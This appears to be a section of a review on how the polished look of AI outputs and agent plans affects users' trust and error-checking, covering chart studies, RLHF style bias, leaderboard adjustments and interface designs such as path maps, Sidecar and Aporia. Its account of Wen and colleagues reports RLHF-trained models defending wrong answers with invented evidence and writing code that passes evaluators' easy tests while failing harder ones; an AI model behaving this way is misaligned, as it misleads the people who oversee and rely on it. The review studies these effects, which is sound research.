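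The results for charts are also mixed. Wood, Isenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Sketchy Rendering for Information Visualization*, had 52 people comment on charts drawn in a normal computer style or with wobbly, hand-drawn lines. People added a median of 7 annotations to the sketchy charts and 6 to the normal ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. When asked to criticize a badly designed network diagram, 42% of those who saw the sketchy version suggested how to rearrange it, compared with 25% of those who saw the normal version. With so few people, that gap could easily be chance. About equal shares of the two groups commented on the incorrect legend, which is closer to the kind of error a user needs to catch in a plan.

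The sketchy style may therefore have encouraged people to propose a different design without helping them notice wrong information. That would matter for plans, because a user may need both to tell the agent to take another approach and to notice that a date is wrong.

### Finish and credibility

People also tend to believe polished charts more than rough ones. *Visualizing Trust* (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared charts that presented the same data in different styles. In the first experiment, 148 people rated the credibility of the message from 1 to 7. Plain charts averaged 5.04, charts built from realistic images 4.88, and cartoon-style charts with hand-drawn elements 3.76.

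The second experiment varied the features separately. Each of 160 people ranked six versions of a chart by credibility on four topics. Replacing an ordinary font with a hand-drawn one lowered a chart by about 2.75 places. Cartoon-style bars lowered it by about one place, and color raised it by about one.

The lettering alone changed how much people believed the same numbers. One participant trusted a plain chart because it seemed "more focused on the facts than the design", although the plain look was also a design choice. Song and colleagues suggest that people have learned to associate the default look of office software with scientific detachment. The experiments didn't include false data, so they can't show whether people would have caught more errors in the versions they found less credible.

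However, more polish doesn't always bring more trust. In the second experiment, 22 of the 160 participants ranked the plain charts as the least credible. MIT SHASS's *Charts can be social artifacts that communicate more than just data* reports that some viewers distrusted charts so neatly arranged that they looked like advertisements. People seem to trust a style when they associate it with careful work, and those associations vary.

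### Documents and apps made by Claude

In the *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) looked for a similar pattern in ordinary use of its model Claude. It analyzed 9,830 multi-turn conversations from one week in January 2026 and recorded whether each contained any of 11 behaviors that it considers signs of skilled use. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, an app or a piece of code. The table shows how those conversations differed from the rest.

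| What the user did | Difference when Claude made an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Noticed missing context | −5.2 |

Users gave more instructions when they wanted an artifact but challenged the result less often. The drops are only a few percentage points, but they are unlikely to be due to chance with this many conversations. A drop of 3.1 points in the share of users who question the reasoning would be minor if half of them normally do, but large if only one in ten does.

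In the same data, conversations in which users refined the work were 5.6 times as likely to include questions about Claude's reasoning as those in which they didn't. Artifact conversations included more refinement, which makes it more surprising that they included less questioning.

Anthropic suggests that users may treat work as finished if it looks finished, but it also offers two other explanations. The first is that some tasks involve fewer facts to check, such as making a colorful birthday invitation rather than judging whether a contract is valid. The second is that users may check the work outside the chat. A programmer can run a script, see it fail and fix it without telling Claude, and that programmer would appear in the analysis as someone who never questioned the result. Users may also silently compare an answer with what they already know.

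The index can't separate these explanations, partly because it didn't measure how finished the output looked. It counts an ugly script as an artifact but may not count a beautifully formatted answer in the chat.

### How training on ratings rewards a finished look

Models produce polished output partly because of how developers train them. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually shortened to RLHF. Suppose a user asks for a plan to move a company's email to a new provider, and the model writes two answers. Answer A is two sentences long. It says that the right provider depends on the number of mailboxes, which the user hasn't given, and asks for it. Answer B has four bold headings and twelve numbered steps, and silently assumes 20 mailboxes. Training could then go as follows:

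1. A person rating the answers has a minute or two and can't check how many mailboxes the company has. B looks more thorough, so the rater picks B.
2. The developer collects many such choices and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. If raters often pick longer answers with headings, the reward model learns to score length and headings highly, even when they add nothing.
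3. The developer trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model produces more headings and numbered steps, including in plans that depend on a guess.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Raters may be trying to pick the better answer, and the longer, tidier one often is better. The problem arises when it isn't and the rater can't tell.

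Chatbot Arena has provided the best-known estimate of how much style affects people's choices. On this website, users type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The research group that ran it described the analysis in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). The usual ranking gives each model a strength score and predicts votes from the difference between the two scores. LMSYS added terms for differences in style:

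log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + (weight × style difference) for each feature

For length, the style difference starts from this fraction:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Comparing a 520-word answer with a 500-word one gives 0.02, while comparing a 40-word answer with a 20-word one gives 0.33, because the second pair differs much more in proportion. LMSYS counted tokens, the word fragments that models process, instead of words. LMSYS then put all the features on a comparable scale and estimated their weights from the votes.

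| Features in the analysis | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

If two models are equally strong, a one-unit advantage in length raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, while the same advantage in lists raises it to only about 51%. The weight for lists is much higher when the analysis leaves out length, presumably because answers with more lists also tend to be longer. On these figures, most of the advantage of a "polished" answer came from its length. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer answers also made readers more confident.

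The adjustment still changed the ranking considerably. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. But LMSYS observed votes without varying the style of otherwise identical answers. A long answer may win because it contains a useful explanation, and the adjustment would then wrongly treat some of its quality as style.

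All of these models are now obsolete, but the operators of such rankings still treat style as a problem. A follow-up paper, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), added emojis and emotional tone to the adjustment. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another ranking that also adjusts for length and formatting. In late October 2026, Chatbot Arena's text ranking showed the style-adjusted version by default, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*.

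The influence of style also depends on the task. In August 2025, LMArena reported in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, so it went back to the unadjusted ranking for search while it studied the difference. Search is closer to what agents do than ordinary chat is, so the weights from 2024 may not apply to agents' plans.

Adjusting a public ranking doesn't remove the preference from the data that developers train on. *From Lists to Emojis* found that models trained to predict preferences favor lists, links, bold text and emojis, and that biased examples could introduce a significant bias even when they made up less than 1% of the training data. A small share of careless ratings could therefore have a lasting effect.

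Using an AI to judge the answers doesn't solve the problem either. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, 2025) found that AI judges prioritized style over factual accuracy and safety. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities made the AI judges in that study notably better at assessing it. It made no significant difference to crowdworkers' ratings, perhaps because a separate score does little to help people who can't check the facts.

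### More approval without more correct answers

The Chatbot Arena analysis measured people's preferences, which may have little to do with whether they accept errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested their acceptance of errors directly by comparing models before and after training on ratings.

In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, several times what most people can read in that time, so evaluators had to rely partly on the model's argument. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

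The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with general preferences from Chatbot Arena and once with people's judgments of similar arguments. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they imitated how people check programs. Students in a pilot study had tried an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests.

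| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The last column counts only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. The evaluators weren't told which version they were judging, and they earned more for correct decisions.

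After training, the question-answering model defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and arguments that were consistent but false. The programming model wrote programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests but failed harder ones. It also made fewer of the common mistakes people look for.

These results only partly support the argument about visual finish. They show that training can make wrong output harder to reject, but mostly through the content of the arguments and code. The researchers didn't vary headings or layout, and the programs became less readable after training. A model can therefore win approval by looking tidy or by being hard to check, depending on what its evaluators reward.

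The models were also small and are now several generations old, and the evaluators had little time. Developers who reward a model for passing thorough tests, or give evaluators hours instead of minutes, should see less of this. Plans are a difficult case because many can't be tested before someone carries them out. A user who glances at a plan and clicks "approve" is also more like Wen and colleagues' hurried evaluators than an expert with hours to spare.

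### Rules for honest presentation and a rewritten plan

Developers can also give their models rules about honesty. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a public document, as the company's formal framework for model behavior. Its defaults cover honesty, factuality and style, according to Guo and Wolfe (2026), who introduced tests of how well models follow it. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* records that the first version, from 2024, already listed "Express uncertainty" as a default behavior.

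Such a rule is easier to apply to sentences than to layout. If a model writes "the system accepts 50 requests a second" without having checked, it should say that it isn't sure. But a plan can also put a step the agent tested directly above one it guessed, in the same type and with the same numbering. Even if every sentence is true, readers will tend to assume both steps are equally well founded.

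One way to avoid this is to state the basis of each step. The made-up plan below does this for a web page like the one described earlier, where customers look up the status of a claim. Nobody has tested whether writing plans this way helps people find errors.

| The plan as an agent might write it | The same plan with the basis of each step |
|---|---|
| 1. Get the claim's status from the claims system. | 1. Get the claim's status from the claims system. **Tested:** a request for one sample claim returned its status. |
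| 2. Store each answer for ten minutes, because the system accepts at most 50 requests a second. | 2. Store each answer for ten minutes, because the system accepts at most 50 requests a second. **Looked up:** the limit is in the system's manual, dated 2023. The ten minutes are **assumed**. |
| 3. Show the customer the status. | 3. Show the customer the status. **Assumed:** customers may see every status, including "suspected fraud". |

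The plan on the left looks finished, and an engineer might approve it in seconds. The version on the right proposes the same work but gives her three questions to follow up: whether the manual is out of date, whether ten minutes is too long for a customer to see an old status, and, most importantly, whether the company wants to tell customers that it suspects them of fraud.

The words "tested" and "looked up" are useful only if they are true. The same model writes the plan and the labels, and if raters prefer plans with many steps marked "tested", training could teach it to use the word too freely. It would be safer for the software to add "tested" itself, and only when it has a record of the test that the user can open. Even then, one successful request doesn't show that the step will work for every claim. (Experiments on whether marks of confidence improve people's judgment come in "Checklists,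 citations and confidence marks".)

An interface could also make only the assumed steps look unfinished. In one of Wood and colleagues' tasks, people commented on two pie charts side by side. The chart on the right received 45% of the annotations when both charts had the normal style, and 54% when it alone was sketchy. The sketchy style may have drawn attention to the chart, though that could have been because it was unusual.

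However, people may not know what a rough line means. In *Evaluating Sketchiness as a Visual Variable for the Depiction of Qualitative Uncertainty* (2012), Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and colleagues found sketchy lines about as intuitive as blurred ones for showing uncertainty, but people preferred dashed lines to both. According to Wood and colleagues, users also generally didn't connect sketchy lines with inaccurate measurements. The word "assumed" is easier to understand, so a designer who draws a rough outline around a guessed step should probably keep the word inside it.

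## Assumptions and alternatives that a plan leaves out

Marking a step "assumed" works only for assumptions that the plan mentions. An agent also makes choices that the plan leaves out, and these are harder to catch than an error in a step, such as a wrong date, which a user can compare with the date she knows. She has to think of an omitted choice herself, and the steps she sees may all be correct.

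### A car that won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012), in *Fault Trees*, a reprint of their 1978 paper, measured how well people allow for what a display omits. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. They tested how changes to a tree for "a car fails to start" affect people's judgment of it.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment that used a tree diagram of reasons a car might not start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Some participants saw the full tree, and others saw a version without three of the named branches. They imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and estimated how many delays belonged to each branch. Anyone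 who allowed for the missing causes would have counted them under "all other problems".

| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" if people had allowed for the gap | "Other" with the shortened tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
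| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Students who saw the full tree blamed starting, ignition and mischief for 39% of the delays. When those branches were missing, "other" grew by only about 6 percentage points, and most of the rest went to the causes still listed. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%, even though the instructions warned that the branches probably didn't cover every possibility. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought starting failures were less likely overall, so a plan that leaves out ways to fail might look safer as well as more complete.

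The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the gaps as ordinary people, but their figures show the mechanics doing a little better than that. With the same branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing branches' share to "other", compared with 16% for the students. The groups of mechanics were very small, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

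A weakness of the experiment is that the 46.8% is an estimate by other students who saw those branches, not the true share of failures. Naming a cause may make people overestimate its share, just as leaving it out makes them underestimate it. The results therefore show that the display affects people's estimates, but not which display produced the better ones.

Researchers also disagree about why this happens. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations, which are roughly that people don't think of causes they can't see (availability), are unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). If users don't think of the alternatives, showing some in a plan should help. But if they trust the author to have covered everything, a longer list might strengthen that trust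 and make them less likely to look for what is still missing.

### The right price for the wrong class

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypothetical example to show how a user can check an agent's work carefully and still miss an unstated assumption. A teacher asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children aged 7 to 9 and six adults. The teacher reviews what the agent did, confirms that the price it returned matches the aquarium's website and fits the budget, and tells it to buy the tickets. When the class arrives, it owes a surcharge because the agent had assumed that all the students lived in the state.

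The researchers call the agent's price "task-valid", because it fits the request, but not "user-valid", because it doesn't fit this class. The teacher mentioned the children's ages because she expected them to affect the price, but left out where they lived because she had no idea that it mattered. (In the earlier Magentic-UI study, the agent made the opposite guess about a family's residence.) A better agent might notice that residence matters, but it would still need to be told or find out where the children live.

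Listing the assumption beside the price, as the requirements display in that study did, would have given the teacher a chance to object. She would still have had to realize that there was another price and that it was higher. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore propose showing the alternatives themselves, in what they call an agentic path map. A simple one for the trip might look like this, with invented prices of $15 per child and $25 per adult for residents, $20 and $30 for everyone else, and 10% off for school groups:

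| Does the class live in the state? | Ordinary tickets | School-group tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | $900 | $810 |
| No | $1,180 | $1,062 |

The teacher can now see that residence changes the total by $250 to $280 and that a group discount exists, without having to know to ask about either.

### One analysis or several

The researchers tested the idea on data analysis, where defensible choices about the same data can lead to opposite conclusions. They recruited 48 people who knew some statistics, mostly through their university. Each person worked on two questions: whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether size affects who wins fights between capuchin monkeys. The researchers had nine analyses for each question, some with positive results and some with negative, and told participants that the results came from an AI.

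For one question, each participant saw a single analysis, either the one with the highest result of the nine or the one with the lowest. For the other question, half of the participants saw all nine analyses and half saw three (the lowest, the middle and the highest). Multiple analyses appeared in a grid with a column for each analysis and a row for each possible choice, such as which statistical model to use or whether to take gender into account.

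The single-analysis display also listed the choices behind the result, and participants could click each one to read the reason for it. The comparison therefore comes close to testing the effect of adding alternatives to a list of assumptions.

Participants gave their best estimate and a range of plausible values before and after seeing the results. The researchers calculated the weight of advice, using the displayed result as the AI's estimate. When the screen showed several results, they used the most extreme one in the direction the person had moved. For example, someone who starts at 0, sees results of −1, 0.5 and 2, and moves to 0.6 has moved 0.6 of the 2 units toward the extreme result, which gives a weight of 0.6 / 2 = 0.3. The researchers treat a high weight on an extreme result as over-reliance.

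| Outcome | Change when people saw several analyses | Standardized effect (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice on an extreme result | −0.28 | −0.63 (−0.99 to −0.24) |
| Distance of final estimate from the middle result | −0.95 standard units | −0.38 (−0.76 to 0.00) |
| Width of the plausible range | +0.02 of the scale | 0.09 (−0.23 to 0.39) |
| Review time | +138 seconds | 0.96 (0.68 to 1.25) |
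| Mental load from the task (1–9) | +0.67 | 0.40 (0.10 to 0.70) |
| Mental load from the presentation (1–9) | +0.41 | 0.31 (−0.06 to 0.67) |
| Productive mental effort (1–9) | +0.18 | 0.17 (−0.17 to 0.50) |

The researchers registered all seven predictions in advance, and the drop in the weight of advice is well supported. They call the drop very large, but on their scale anything from 0.4 up is very large. By the more common rule for differences in standard deviations, where 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, it is medium to large. They also departed from their registered plan by removing extreme values of the measure, because, they say, the data had large outliers.

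The least supported prediction was that readers would become less sure of the answer when defensible analyses disagreed even about whether an effect was positive or negative. Participants moved closer to the middle result, but their plausible ranges were hardly any wider than after a single analysis. The researchers estimated a 74% probability that the ranges had widened at all. Several participants said they had widened their range because of the disagreement, but others settled on the middle analysis or tried to work out which one was correct. One chose the analysis that best matched their own beliefs. That would be sensible when planning a school trip, because the teacher knows where the children live, but it's a poor way to judge which monkeys win fights.

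The experiment probably exaggerates how much alternatives would help in practice. The single analysis was always the most extreme one available, which is a good test of whether people anchor on what they see. An agent that picked one of the nine analyses at random would usually land closer to the middle, and a user who followed it would be less misled. Some of the drop also comes from the particular numbers shown. In the example above, a person who just averaged −1, 0.5 and 2 would move to 0.5, a weight of only 0.25, without thinking about the choices behind the numbers.

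The questions had no agreed right answer and participants didn't have to decide anything, so this isn't over-reliance in the sense of acting on something wrong either.

It isn't clear how many alternatives a display should include. Showing nine analyses instead of three lowered the weight of advice by a further 0.20 standard deviations, but the interval runs from −0.74 to 0.34. Nine also seemed to add mental load and reduce productive effort, with equally wide intervals. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that three could be a good compromise. That's reasonable, since three columns are easier to read than nine, but groups of 24 people are too small to confirm it.

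The best argument for showing alternatives may be that participants suggested few specific ones themselves. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only 6 of the 48 named a specific different variable or model. Another ten wanted to change the variables or the model but didn't say how. One said they would try different approaches but weren't sure "what exactly those would entail". These people had some training in statistics and had just read about how the analysis worked, so a teacher buying tickets is unlikely to do better.

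### Naming choices while the agent works

An interface can also point out the agent's choices before the work is finished. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 daily users of agents about what they do during waits of up to several minutes. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes or wrong assumptions, but most found its trace hard to follow. One person without a technical background had given up trying to judge it and said, "I basically trust it."

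The researchers then built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat. A second model reads the agent's trace and output, and the panel shows cards for decisions the agent made that the user's request left open. If a user asks for an app to organize a potluck, a card might show the formula the agent chose for calculating the number of dishes from the number of guests. Other cards contain ideas to explore, such as tracking allergies. Users can open a card, ask about it in the panel or ignore it, but the panel can't change the agent's work.

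Sixteen employees of a large technology company each spent about 15 minutes on one task with Sidecar and 15 on another without it. Half made short videos and half built small web tools. Afterwards they rated both sessions from 1 to 7.

| Statement | Median without Sidecar | Median with Sidecar | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| My attention drifted away from the task | 6 | 3 | .018 |
| I considered alternatives I wouldn't have thought of | 4 | 6 | .021 |
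| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5 | .003 |
| I understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5 | .268 |
| I noticed choices the AI made that I hadn't asked for | 5 | 6 | .242 |

The logs are consistent with the attention ratings. Participants spent 35% of the waiting time in other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it.

The last row matters most because the decision cards are meant to make people notice such choices. The change in that row wasn't statistically significant, but with 16 people, a real improvement could easily go undetected. The question is also a weak test, because people who overlook a choice don't know it and may still rate themselves highly. A better test would be to plant some unwanted choices and count how many people object to them.

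The interviews afterwards are more encouraging. Six participants said that Sidecar had helped them notice a decision they didn't want while the agent was still working. One realized what kind of game the agent was building in time to change course. Without Sidecar, the same person didn't understand what the agent was doing until the finished interface appeared.

But the cards could distract people. Many participants said they paid more attention to the panel than to the agent's code. One designer wanted to know where the agent had got the spacing and the font, but she saw cards about an algorithm, which she was happy to leave to the agent. The study also compared the whole panel with no panel, so the benefits may have come from having somewhere to chat and jot down ideas rather than from the cards. Five participants said novelty was one reason for their interest.

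### Design questions before the code

Aporia, a research tool for programmers, turns a goal into yes-or-no questions about how the software should behave, and makes the user answer them before the agent writes any code (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026, *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*). For a website that manages papers submitted to a conference, it might ask whether to hide reviewers' names from authors. The user can read arguments for both answers, look at the relevant code, and add a comment. Each answer goes into an editable list called the Decision Bank, and the agent writes tests to check that the code follows that answer.

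An ordinary plan might state the same decision: "Reviewer identities should be hidden from authors." A programmer could agree with that and approve the plan without considering whether to hide the authors' names from the reviewers too. The question might not mention this either, but in the researchers' illustration, reading it reminds the programmer that he wants both groups' names hidden.

Fourteen programmers, including six professional engineers, used Aporia for one 25-minute task and Claude Code for another. Both tools ran on the same model. Afterwards, without looking at the code, participants described the rules they had built, such as who could see which parts of a paper. The researchers compared these descriptions with what the code did.

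On average, 4.7% of the rules participants described after using Aporia conflicted with the code, compared with 12.1% after using Claude Code. The difference was statistically significant. Participants described about the same number of rules with each tool, so this amounts to roughly 0.5 wrong descriptions per person with Aporia and 1.25 with Claude Code.

Kasibatla and colleagues conclude that Aporia gave people a more accurate picture of their code. That may be right, but better code would also reduce conflicts between participants' descriptions and what the code did. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let them open the PDFs. Either the participant had misunderstood the program or the agent had failed to carry out a decision that the participant understood. Aporia automatically ran tests for every decision, while Claude Code wrote tests for only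 five of the fourteen participants, so Aporia's agent may have followed instructions more faithfully.

The researchers also counted rules that were in the code but missing from the participant's description. Participants left out an average of 1.7 such rules with Aporia and 2.6 with Claude Code, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .124). Sidecar and Aporia both did well on several other measures, but the result is inconclusive for this one, which comes closest to measuring whether people notice hidden choices.

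Participants using Aporia made about three times as many active decisions but didn't report a significantly higher workload. Nine said its questions raised points they hadn't considered. With Claude Code, seven expressed doubts about their design only when they had to describe it in the survey. One of them said, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan."

However, asking users questions doesn't guarantee that they will think about the answers. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions, and four found some irrelevant. Participants liked that yes-or-no questions were easy to answer, but this also makes them easy to approve without thinking, much like a plan.

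### Asking first or showing afterwards

None of these studies compared asking users questions first with showing them alternatives afterwards on the same tasks. Path maps and Sidecar raised mental load and Aporia didn't, but this doesn't show that questions are less work, because the comparison conditions differed. Without Aporia, users had to deal with Claude Code's plan, whereas without Sidecar, they had little to do but wait.

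An agent has the most reason to ask first when a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models the decision in terms of expected regret, roughly the average loss from acting now instead of finding out more. In the trip example, if there is a 30% chance that the class lives in another state and the surcharge is $280, buying without asking costs the school 0.3 × $280 = $84 on average, so a ten-second question is well worth asking. If the chance is 1%, the average loss is $2.80, and the teacher might prefer not to be interrupted. Questions can also draw out wishes that a plan doesn't, as Kumar and colleagues found with their spreadsheet users.

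An agent with twenty open choices could ask twenty questions, but most of the answers would make no difference. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues argue that interrupting the user about every choice is impractical. They also point out that people may not know what they want until they see the options. For example, a teacher who has never heard of group tickets can't say whether she wants them.

It's also hard for an agent to ask a good question before it has looked into the task. It may not learn that residence affects the price until it opens the aquarium's website. *Ambig-SWE* (2025), which studied the questions that coding agents ask about incomplete requests, offers some evidence for looking first. Claude Sonnet models explored the code before asking and needed about four questions. Models that asked straight away needed roughly five or six to learn about as much, and some of those questions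 were about details they could have found in the code.

For many tasks, then, the best time to raise a choice is after the agent has looked things up and before it does anything hard to undo. The agent can find all four aquarium prices without any risk, show them to the teacher, and buy nothing until she has picked one. This combines showing afterwards, for the search, with asking first, for the purchase. It's less useful when the work itself takes a lot of time or computing, such as building four versions of a website so that the user can choose one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues didn't measure what the extra computing would cost.

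Either way, the agent has to recognize that it's making a choice, which is the weakest point of all these designs. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), a user asks for code to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asks whether this means sorting and in which order, while the much older CodeLlama-70B sorts the list by ascending ID number without asking. Developers can prompt agents to look for such gaps. One prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) instructs the agent to rate from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves open. A rating of 0.5 means the agent would be guessing at a preference the user probably has, and the agent must ask if its rating is above a set threshold.

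According to *CONTRA* (2026), newer models still often fail to ask necessary questions when a method, such as Edwards and Schuster's Ask-or-Assume (2026), leaves it to the model to decide whether to ask. *CONTRA* presents a rival method, so its criticism of the others may be biased. But it tested four recent models with the same limit of five questions, and its own method, which searches for possible questions and then filters them, scored best with all four. That method also found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code did.

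The path-map experiment avoided this problem because its alternatives came from a benchmark in which expert analysts had worked out the defensible choices. Every option on the screen was therefore reasonable, and the set covered a wide range of results. A deployed agent would have to write its own list. If the agent's list leaves out residence, it might offer the teacher a choice between morning and afternoon tickets, all at the residents' price. Like the students with the shortened fault tree, she would see a neat set of options with the important one missing. A note saying that other assumptions may apply probably wouldn't help much, since the students had a similar warning and a branch labeled "all other problems", and they still underestimated how much belonged in it.

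## Checklists, citations and confidence marks

Even if the agent lists every assumption it made about the aquarium trip, the teacher still has to check the facts in the plan, such as the price per child and the refund rules, and the evidence for each may be on any of thirty screenshots. Designers try to make this easier by marking the plan or its result. A tick beside a requirement, a citation after a claim or a highlight on a doubtful word can take the user straight to what needs checking.

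The danger is that the mark replaces the check. A tick that opens the right screenshot saves the teacher several minutes if she clicks it. If she doesn't, the tick shows only that something in the software counted the requirement as met, and she may buy the tickets feeling surer than she would have without it. (The next section works out when a check is worth its cost.)

### Ticks beside an agent's requirements

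The requirements list scored better than the flowchart and the cited text, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues developed it further and tested it in a controlled experiment. Twelve new participants, also employees of a large technology company, judged the results of eight finished tasks, four shown with Magentic-UI's ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half of the results in each set were wrong. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. Participants had about five minutes per task and could search the web freely.

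In the new display, each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent hadn't found enough information, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. A separate list showed the agent's assumptions. Clicking an icon scrolled the trace to the relevant passage and highlighted the evidence on the screenshot.

The counts in the table don't appear in the paper, but they follow from its percentages and average ratings.

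| | Ordinary trace | Linked requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| All results judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to reject a wrong result | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right result (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

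Participants caught the same number of errors with the ordinary trace as with the new display. The four-point difference in accuracy (g = 0.18, interval −0.52 to 0.94) comes entirely from two correct results that participants rejected when they had the ordinary trace.

The paper's main claim for the new display is that people found errors faster, by about 40 seconds on average. However, the interval for this effect (g = −0.65, −1.54 to 0.12) includes zero.

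The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong result were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one, but with the new display the two groups were about equally sure. Losing that doubt could matter, because someone who feels unsure might ask a colleague before paying. The evidence is thin, though, because each average for wrongly accepted results covers only 11 answers, and the interval for the rise in confidence (g = 0.85, 0.01 to 1.88) barely excludes zero. The researchers also didn't test whether the extra confidence leads to worse decisions.

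Users were probably confident partly because the ticks followed the agent's own account. As in the earlier comparison, the researchers followed the trace even where it was false, so a requirement could get a green tick by mistake. In the failed pizza order, where the log counted three items instead of two, this display would have ticked "add three items" and linked it to evidence that might show only two. A user could have caught the mistake by opening the screenshot, but the tick would have given anyone who only glanced at it another reason to think the count was right.

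Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the highly visible green check marks contributed to the false confidence. One participant complained that the check mark made the agent seem "100% confident". Another accepted a result because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense. Many participants checked the parts that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

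A full version of this display would need software to assign the ticks. The researchers suggest automated judges, but a second model that reads only the agent's log would assign a tick based on the same false entry. A program that counts the items in the cart would avoid this error. For the many requirements that no program can test, such as "suitable for young children", a neutral "evidence here" link would not imply, as a tick does, that the requirement is met.

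The experiment may understate how much the displays differ in daily use. Many participants did the task themselves in the browser, which would help them equally with either display, and several said they wouldn't do this for everyday tasks. When users don't do the task themselves, the links might help more, or the ticks might mislead more.

Extra material has also raised confidence without improving accuracy in other research. In one of the three studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing an AI's prediction made people more accurate, while adding an explanation only made them more confident. But the effect evidently depends on the task. In another of the three studies, which used questions from a law-school admission test, people were best at both accepting right answers and overriding wrong ones when they saw explanations from a language model.

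### Citations and whether people open them

A citation implies that the user can check a claim. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether the presence of citations is enough to raise trust. They had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some people got answers without citations, and others got one or five per answer. Each citation was a number that revealed a web address when the user hovered over it. For some participants the addresses came from a search for the answer's text, and for others the software picked them at random from earlier participants' questions.

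Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Including citations clearly raised trust, but the difference between one and five could easily be due to chance.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but their figures support this only weakly. In their statistical model, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.27 points less, leaving random citations with a gain of about 0.13. They report no direct test of that gain over all the answers, and a rough calculation suggests it could be chance. It's also unclear how participants could have trusted random citations less, since they checked the citations of only 193 out of 1,976 answers and saw just a number for the rest. The two groups may have differed in how trusting they were.

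The low rate of checking is the more useful result. Participants rated more than 90% of the cited answers without even looking at a web address. Those who did check gave lower ratings, though they may have checked because they already doubted the answer. The study didn't record whether the answers were right, so it can't show whether the extra trust was misplaced.

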